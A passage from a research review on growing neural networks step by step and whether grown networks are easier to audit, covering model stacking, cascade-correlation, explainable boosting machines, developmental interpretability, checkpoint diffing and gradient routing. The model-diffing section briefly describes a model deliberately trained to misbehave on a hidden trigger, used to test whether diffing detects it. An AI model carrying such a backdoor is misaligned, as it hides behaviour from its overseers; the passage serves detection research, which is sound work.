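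The disagreement with Kapl and colleagues may come from how the two studies set up their comparisons. Kapl and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 235 per parameter, while Singh and colleagues gave every model the same amount of computation, enough for only about two tokens per parameter at full size. In a longer experiment by Singh and colleagues, with 20 billion tokens, a model grown on progressively harder text scored 42.3%, compared with 39.7% for a full-size model given the same progression of texts and 38.4% for an ordinary model.

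That last comparison suggests that growth helped beyond the effect of the order of the texts. Singh and colleagues' perplexity figures are harder to interpret, because the ordinary model did worse after 20 billion tokens (26.3) than after 2.5 billion (20.8).

### What developers have built

Accounts differ on how common growth is. Mallik and colleagues describe it as largely absent from production. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, calls it an open secret, saying that many laboratories use it but few explain it. One of Shravan's examples is weak, because OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report only that it had predicted the model's performance from smaller training runs, which doesn't require growing one model into another. But several other developers have described growing their own models.

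*FLM-101B* (2023) reports training a 101-billion-parameter model on a $100,000 budget by growing it. It acknowledges that its developers had too few resources to compare different growth schedules properly. Du and colleagues point out that the developers also didn't train a model of the same size from scratch, so the contribution of growth is unknown. A later project, Tele-FLM, grew a model from 52 billion to a trillion parameters.

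Other developers enlarge models that have already finished training. SOLAR grew from 7 to 10.7 billion parameters this way. Its method takes two copies of a model with n layers, removes the last m layers from one and the first m from the other, and stacks the remaining 2(n − m) layers. With n = 32 and m = 8, the result has 48 layers. LLaMA Pro inserted new layers between the existing ones and trained only the new ones, mainly on mathematics and code.

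The Chinese company Meituan used growth to train LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies, and continued training the resulting 28-layer model. The first main stage of training used about 20 trillion tokens, so training the smaller model first saved well under 1% of the computation. Meituan grew the model because, in its smaller experiments, stacked models learned faster and ended up better than models that started with random weights. The report also warns that training the smaller model for too long may make the larger one learn less from each token, as Liew and Kato found.

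*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the most detailed recent case, a mixture-of-experts model with 209 billion parameters, of which about 14 billion are active for each token. Its developers grew it four times while training it on 13.4 trillion tokens. After the second and third growth steps, they lowered the learning rate and raised it again over 100 steps.

| Growth step | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
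| More active experts per token | Rose slightly for a few steps, then fell below the level expected without growth |
| More layers, by stacking | Jumped, then fell below its old level within 100 steps |
| More experts, copied with noise | Jumped and took much longer to recover |
| More active experts again | Same as after the first growth step |

A jump like this doesn't mean the model has lost what it learned. Bu's model also had a large jump when layers were added, and still ended up far ahead of one that started from scratch at that point. But a test during the jump would measure a temporarily damaged model. Waiting for the model to recover has the same drawback as it did with NEAT, because the old weights change in the meantime.

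The training data for InfiX-V1 also changed as the model grew, with more rare and factual material when experts were added and harder mathematics and code when layers were added. The new mixtures were blended in gradually to avoid sudden changes. Changing the data may well produce a better model, but it makes it harder to tell whether a change in behaviour came from the new parts or the new data.

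### When a growth step fails quietly

Some growth errors don't cause a spike in the loss. Shravan trained a model of about 119 billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors, growing it in four stages from 1.8 billion parameters through mixture-of-experts models of 5 and 9 billion. Several mistakes in enlarging the model broke something the training relied on, yet the model still loaded normally or the loss looked plausible. Shravan considers these silent failures the most expensive kind, because training continues on a faulty model.

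The last stage is also a rare large example of training with old weights fixed. Shravan stored the expert weights in a compressed form and trained adapters with 2.26 billion parameters on top of them, instead of training the more than 100 billion parameters in the experts themselves. This cut the optimiser's memory for the experts by a factor of about 45. But compression rounds the weights, so the fixed weights were not exact copies of those in the previous stage. Shravan measured success by falling loss on new text and reports no benchmark scores, so it is unclear how much quality the model lost.

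### Do results at one size predict the next?

For the loss, the evidence is fairly encouraging. *InfiX-V1* reports two curves from a series of test models:

L = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597) for ordinary training

L = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) for models that grew in depth once

Setting the two losses equal gives a compute ratio of (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597), or about 0.80, so the grown models need about 20% less computation. However, the developers fitted both curves with the same exponent, which forces the reduction to be 20% at every scale, so the curves can't show whether it changes as models get larger. Bu fitted the exponents separately and found that the advantage of growing increased with scale, though only in models of up to 2 billion parameters.

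Small runs can also help developers decide when to grow a model. Bu found that a grown model took about as long to catch up with a full-size one whether growth came early or late, as long as the learning rate stayed constant. A developer can therefore measure the catch-up time in a short run and grow the model at least that long before the learning rate starts to fall. In Bu's main experiment, the learning rate stayed constant until step 540,000 and catching up took about 40,000 steps, so growing the model at step 480,000 left a margin of about 20,000 steps.

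Predictions about whether a method will work at all are less dependable. Shravan planned to periodically merge the adapters into the main weights and start new ones. This worked in models below 1 billion parameters, but at 120 billion the training became unstable and Shravan abandoned the merging. Widening also has inconsistent benefits. It didn't help in Du and colleagues' tests, but adding experts and activating more of them raised one InfiX-V1 test model's average score by 0.7 points. Adding layers to the same model raised it by 4.8 points.

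### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Two studies directly compared growing a model in one step with growing it in several, and neither found an advantage in taking more steps. Du and colleagues grew one model from 6 to 24 layers in two doublings and another in a single step. The single-step model was 2.4 points more accurate on average, and its perplexity was 0.6 lower. Bu found that growing a model from 0 to 2 to 12 layers gave neither a lower loss nor better efficiency than going straight from 0 to 12, because the loss curves converged.

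Bu's result is encouraging for an inspector because it suggests that an extra growth step may have little downside. Kapl and colleagues' larger models took five growth steps and matched the loss of ordinary training. But their steps were still large for an audit. Each added four layers, with tens of millions of new weights per layer, and the single step in Du and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model added about 5 billion weights. Nobody in these studies tried steps small enough for a person to examine every new part.

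The treatment of old weights also limits what the results say about auditable increments:

| Model or study | Growth | Old weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Usually one step, to four times the depth | All retrained |
| Bu | One step, from no layers or one | All retrained |
| Kapl and colleagues | Four layers at a time | All retrained |
| Singh and colleagues | Three steps, from 8 layers to 16 | Frozen for the first fifth of each later stage, then retrained |
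| LongCat-Flash | One doubling of depth | All retrained |
| InfiX-V1 | Four steps, in width and depth | All retrained |
| LLaMA Pro | New layers in a finished model | Frozen |
| Shravan | Three steps | Experts fixed in the last stage, with adapters on top |

Singh and colleagues briefly froze the old layers to protect what those layers had learned while the new ones were still close to random. An inspector could use that period to study the new layers while the old ones stayed unchanged, but the audit of the old layers would no longer be valid once full training resumed.

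The large savings all come from schedules that retrain everything, so they are not evidence that a developer could freeze approved layers and save as much. Bochkov's language models built on frozen blocks are the closest test, and they ended with higher perplexity than ordinarily trained models. The accounting for the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that most of the benefit of stacking comes from copied layers adapting quickly to their new positions. If so, freezing the original layers would probably lose part of that benefit.

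## Are grown networks easier to inspect?

Growing a network in steps lets an inspector stop after each step and examine what was added. This helps only if people can understand the additions. Researchers have tried to interpret grown networks since 1990, with the most success on models whose parts can respond to only a narrow range of inputs.

### Twelve units on two spirals

Fahlman and Lebiere published pictures of one cascade-correlation network as it learned to tell the two spirals apart. For each of its 12 hidden units, one picture shows the network's output across the plane just before the algorithm added the unit, and another shows where the new unit is active. The first six units follow the first one and a half turns of the spirals in order, each building on the earlier ones to reach a little further round. The later units instead "opportunistically grab chunks" of the remaining error,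 although some still wrap partly around the centre.

This is likely because training rewards a new unit for matching whatever error is left, which at first has the shape of the task but later consists of scattered mistakes. One sentence can therefore describe the first six units, while each later unit needs its own description. Only four of the 100 runs produced a network this small, so a typical network, with about 15 units, may have had more irregular units. The pictures were also possible only because the problem has two inputs, since nobody can draw the full response of a unit with 784 inputs.

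### Measuring what each unit contributes

Psychologists who used cascade-correlation to simulate children's development needed to know what their networks had learned. Looking at the hidden units alone would have missed much of the work, because the inputs also connect directly to the output. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, therefore adapted a method called contribution analysis. For input pattern i, the contribution of unit j to the output is

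cᵢⱼ = wⱼ aᵢⱼ sᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is the unit's activation, wⱼ is its weight to the output, and sᵢ is the sign of the correct answer. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

The exclusive-or network that cascade-correlation built earlier, y = −1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4·AND, shows how this works. When both inputs are 1, the four terms are −1, 2, 2 and −4, which add up to the correct answer of −1. Multiplying them by the sign of that answer gives 1, −2, −2 and 4, so the AND unit contributes the most toward the correct answer, and the two inputs count against it.

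A network with 15 hidden units and 194 training patterns has thousands of contributions. Shultz and Elman summarised them with principal components analysis, which finds a few combined measures, or components, that account for most of the variation. They trained three networks on each problem. In the networks that compared the sum of two numbers with a third number, the hidden unit had the clear role of detecting when the sum equalled the third number. In those trained on a version of exclusive-or with 100 input pairs, the hidden units worked jointly and none had a separate role.

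The two-spirals task was to tell two spirals apart. Each point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, directly across the centre, and the analysis showed that the networks treated the two points alike. But the components did not show how the networks told the spirals apart.

Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, traced part of the problem to the earlier analysis, which rescaled every contribution to the same spread and so hid the effect of large and small weights. They kept the contributions' original sizes and dropped the sign of the correct answer, which a network never receives when it computes its output. In one two-spirals network, six components then accounted for 97.9% of the variation, and two together separated all but 11 points of each spiral. The network also classified those 22 points correctly, so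 other components must have separated them.

The number of hidden units and the weights differed from network to network, but the components were similar. This is encouraging for an inspector who wants a description that holds for more than one training run. However, the components describe the finished network as a whole, and growing the network one unit at a time did not make them easier to find. Shultz and Elman suggested repeating the analysis during training and using it to predict what would go wrong if someone removed a particular unit. They reported neither test, though both would be closer to what auditable increments require.

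### The asthma curve

Explainable boosting machines are the clearest success of stepwise models that people can read. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability of dying, and g converts it to a scale on which the terms can be added. A person can plot each fⱼ as a curve because it depends on one input, and each fᵢⱼ as a coloured map because it depends on two.

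An earlier version of this kind of model revealed a dangerous pattern in medical data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, so that the others could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project rejected them because a simpler system had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The data did contain this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A model that used it to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers could have repaired the neural networks for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else needed repair.

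Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 terms that each used one input and ten that each used a pair. The asthma term again showed a lower risk, but now a doctor could see it and delete or redraw it. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A reader could find these patterns by going through the plots, without suspecting them beforehand.

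The model was no less accurate on this task than two methods based on unrestricted trees. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, was 0.858, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for the other two. Nori and colleagues compared explainable boosting machines with XGBoost, a popular form of ordinary boosting, on five datasets. The explainable machines did at least as well on four and slightly worse on the fifth. However, readable models sometimes score lower. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model with smooth curves scored 0.900 and a black box scored 0.917.

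### Does the order of the steps matter?

Training an explainable boosting machine can take as many as ten thousand steps, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). Each step adds a shallow decision tree that may use only one input, and training goes through the inputs in turn. All the trees for one input add up to a single curve, so nobody has to inspect the individual steps. If one tree adds 0.2 to the risk of everyone over 50 and another adds 0.1 for everyone over 85, the curve for age is 0 up to 50, 0.2 from there to 85, and 0.3 above that. Adding the same two trees in the opposite order would give the same curve. A tree that used both age and blood pressure would not fit into the curve for either input.

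The sequence affects which trees the algorithm learns, but the designers tried to remove this influence. Nori and colleagues made each step very small so that the order of the inputs would not matter. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a modified version that averages the trees. In that version, under certain conditions, fitting one tree for every input at once produces the same final model as fitting one tree at a time for a randomly chosen input.

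*Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes using a separate small neural network for each input and training all of these networks together with backpropagation, instead of in sequence. The result is still a set of curves. Ordinary boosting does add trees in sequence, but each tree can combine several inputs, and Caruana and colleagues class boosted trees as unintelligible.

| | Parts added in sequence | Parts trained together |
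|---|---|---|
| Each part reads one or two inputs | Explainable boosting machine: readable | Neural additive model: readable |
| Each part can combine many inputs | Ordinary boosted trees: hard to read | Ordinary neural network: hard to read |

Readability varies between the rows of the table but not between the columns, so it comes from restricting the inputs each part can use. Explainable boosting machines can also include terms with three inputs, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that their overall explanations do not display these terms.

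A readable model can still mislead someone who uses it to learn about the world. If two inputs always have the same value, a model can assign the whole effect to either input's curve or split it between them. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) tested this with artificial data in which only three inputs had a direct effect. Replacing one of them with a closely related input raised the typical error only from 0.528 to 0.539. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) also found that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another.

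This is less serious for an auditor, because the curves still show exactly what the model will do with any input. But it complicates repairs, because if a doctor deletes the asthma term, a related input such as wheezing may still carry part of the same pattern.

This approach is hard to extend to language models because a curve is useful only if its input means something to a person, as age does. A single number among the thousands inside a transformer usually has no such meaning. Most of what a language model does also depends on combinations of many words. A developer could still apply the principle by limiting which features each new part receives, but most growing methods do the opposite. Each new unit in cascade-correlation receives all the inputs and the outputs of all the earlier units, and a new transformer block receives everything in the running sum.

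### Sudden changes in a smooth run

Ordinary training may also happen in stages, even though nobody adds anything to the network. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for moments when a network's internal structure changes abruptly, and try to explain the finished network through the series of changes that produced it. Supporters of this approach hope to use these moments to decide when to inspect a model, because observers can extrapolate while change is gradual but get little warning of a sudden change.

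The best-known example concerns induction heads, parts of a transformer's attention layers that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ms Okafor" has already appeared, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms". Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form during a short period early in training. Over the same period, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, but the loss curve shows only a small bump.

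A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. It memorised its training examples first, and thousands of epochs later it suddenly began to get new ones right. The researchers worked out the method the finished network used, then measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They found that it had been building up well before the jump. An inspector could have predicted the ability, but only by knowing in advance what to look for.

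Developmental interpretability therefore needs measures that work without knowing the answer. One candidate comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. It considers the weights near the current ones and asks what share of them, V, would raise the loss by less than a small amount ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ, approximately

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. For a network with one weight w and loss w², the loss stays below ε while w is within √ε of zero, so λ is ½. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near zero, and λ is ¼. A lower λ means the weights can vary more freely without raising the loss much, so the solution is in a sense simpler.

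In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated this number throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. Its rises and plateaus divided training into stages in which the model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then the parts of induction heads. The loss curve did not show all of these boundaries.

These were small networks, and the theory strictly describes a weighted average over many possible sets of weights, not one run of gradient descent. Its supporters acknowledge that networks do not learn everything in sudden transitions. In a large model, there might also be too many changes, or too much overlap between them, for anyone to follow. Even so, the known cases weaken the assumption that small steps have small effects, because an ability can appear between two checkpoints of a run in which nobody intervened. They also suggest that the best times to inspect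 a model may not be at its growth steps.

### What changed between two checkpoints?

Other methods compare a model before and after a stage of training. Most rely on a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and describes each internal state of the model as a combination of a few of them. People then interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

In late 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced two ways of using such dictionaries to compare models. Stage-wise diffing starts with a dictionary for the original model and continues training it on the changed one. Researchers then examine the features that shift the most. In a test on a model trained to misbehave when its input contained a trigger, features connected to the planted behaviour were among those that shifted. Separate comparisons helped to distinguish changes in the model from changes in its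 input text.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a direction in the first model and another in the second. If one direction has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist in only one model. This would give an inspector a list of what a stage of training had added.

The list can be wrong, as Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 by comparing a language model before and after chat training. The usual training method penalises the length of each direction, which can erase a weak feature. For example, if a feature has a true strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the original, and the penalty reduces every strength by 0.2 but not below zero, the crosscoder gives 0.8 and 0, so an old feature looks new. The dictionary may also describe the same concept with separate features for the two models.

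Directly limiting the number of active features, instead of using this penalty, greatly reduced these errors. Some of the remaining features specific to the chat model were connected with refusing requests. But such a comparison can only list changes that its dictionary can express. Common dictionary scores are not a reliable safeguard, since dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

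### Choosing where knowledge goes

Instead of searching for what changed, a developer can decide beforehand where certain knowledge will be stored. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as gradient routing. It multiplies the gradient of each training example by a mask:

Δθ = −η m(x) ∇L(x)

Here η is the step size, and the mask m(x) has a one for every weight that example x may change and a zero for the others. For instance, texts about virology might change only a reserved set of units, while other texts train the rest of the network.

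One version of the method temporarily grows the network. It adds units to some layers, routes the chosen material to them, then deletes them and briefly retrains the rest to repair the damage. The chosen ability tended to collect in the new units even when developers had labelled only some of the relevant texts, which matters because labels are rarely complete in practice.

In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a successor called selective gradient masking. They trained a language model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to certain weights, which they then removed. The model needed seven times as many training steps to relearn the biology as a model made to forget it by a conventional method after training. Compared with a model trained on filtered data, it also kept more of its other knowledge for a similar loss of biology.

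Gradient routing meets the condition of separable changes more directly than most growing methods do, and it works within a single training run. Developers can test the separation by deleting the reserved weights and checking what the model can no longer do. But someone has to decide in advance which knowledge matters. The method also doesn't make the remaining weights more readable, and a model whose biology knowledge has been deleted can still use biological facts supplied in the prompt.

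### Are ordinary networks already legible?

The case for building legible networks rests partly on the belief that ordinary training produces illegible ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its feedforward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they used the neurons directly to trace the circuits behind particular outputs. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they assumed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts.

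In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

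If these findings hold widely, a network doesn't have to be grown to have readable units. That lowers the potential benefit of growing one for legibility, since end-to-end training may produce less opaque networks than its critics assumed. Grown networks may have equally readable neurons, though, so the findings are not a reason to prefer end-to-end training. They also don't show whether people can read a whole network, since a large model has millions of neurons and each one's effect depends on many others.

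### A budget for every layer

A recent growing method gives inspectors a running estimate of which units matter. In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, Jin and Li (2026) give every layer the same fixed budget. Every 100 training updates, each unit divides its share of the budget among the units below it, in proportion to how much of its input each one supplies. The algorithm splits a unit in two if its share stays high and removes it if its share stays too low. It doesn't use the loss or the correct answers to decide.

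Jin and Li tested whether this makes networks smaller and more accurate. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units on five kinds of small images, then switched to a stream of tasks that mostly used two of them. With the Adam optimiser, one version was 1.0 points more accurate than an ordinary network and used 24% of the computation. With plain gradient descent, a similar version only matched the ordinary network on the common images and did 5.0 points worse on a kind that had become rare.

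They also silenced units one at a time to see what each did. The results bear on whether audits last, though they don't test legibility. In one setting, within 100 tasks, the algorithm removed 98% of the units that had no measurable use, 67% of those that served images no longer in the stream, and 44% of those that served the common images. By the end it had replaced about 70% of that last group. Accuracy stayed high throughout, so an inspector watching only accuracy would not have noticed that most of the previously examined units were gone.

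The shares could still help decide what to inspect first. In another experiment, removing the quarter of a layer's units with the lowest shares lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Removing the quarter with the highest shares lowered it by 21.5 points in the first layer and 2.7 in the third. A low share is weaker evidence about safety, because a unit that hardly affects average accuracy may matter a great deal for one rare input.

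### No direct comparison

None of these studies measured whether people can audit a grown network more easily than an equally good network trained end to end. The comparison of the two Picbreeder skulls comes closest, but growth alone may not explain why the evolved network was more orderly, because human visitors guided its evolution. Kapl and colleagues matched grown and ordinary language models by loss and found that they used their layers differently, but did not test which were easier to understand. Explainable boosting machines were about as accurate as ordinary boosted models and clearly easier to read, but both kinds of model are built step by step.
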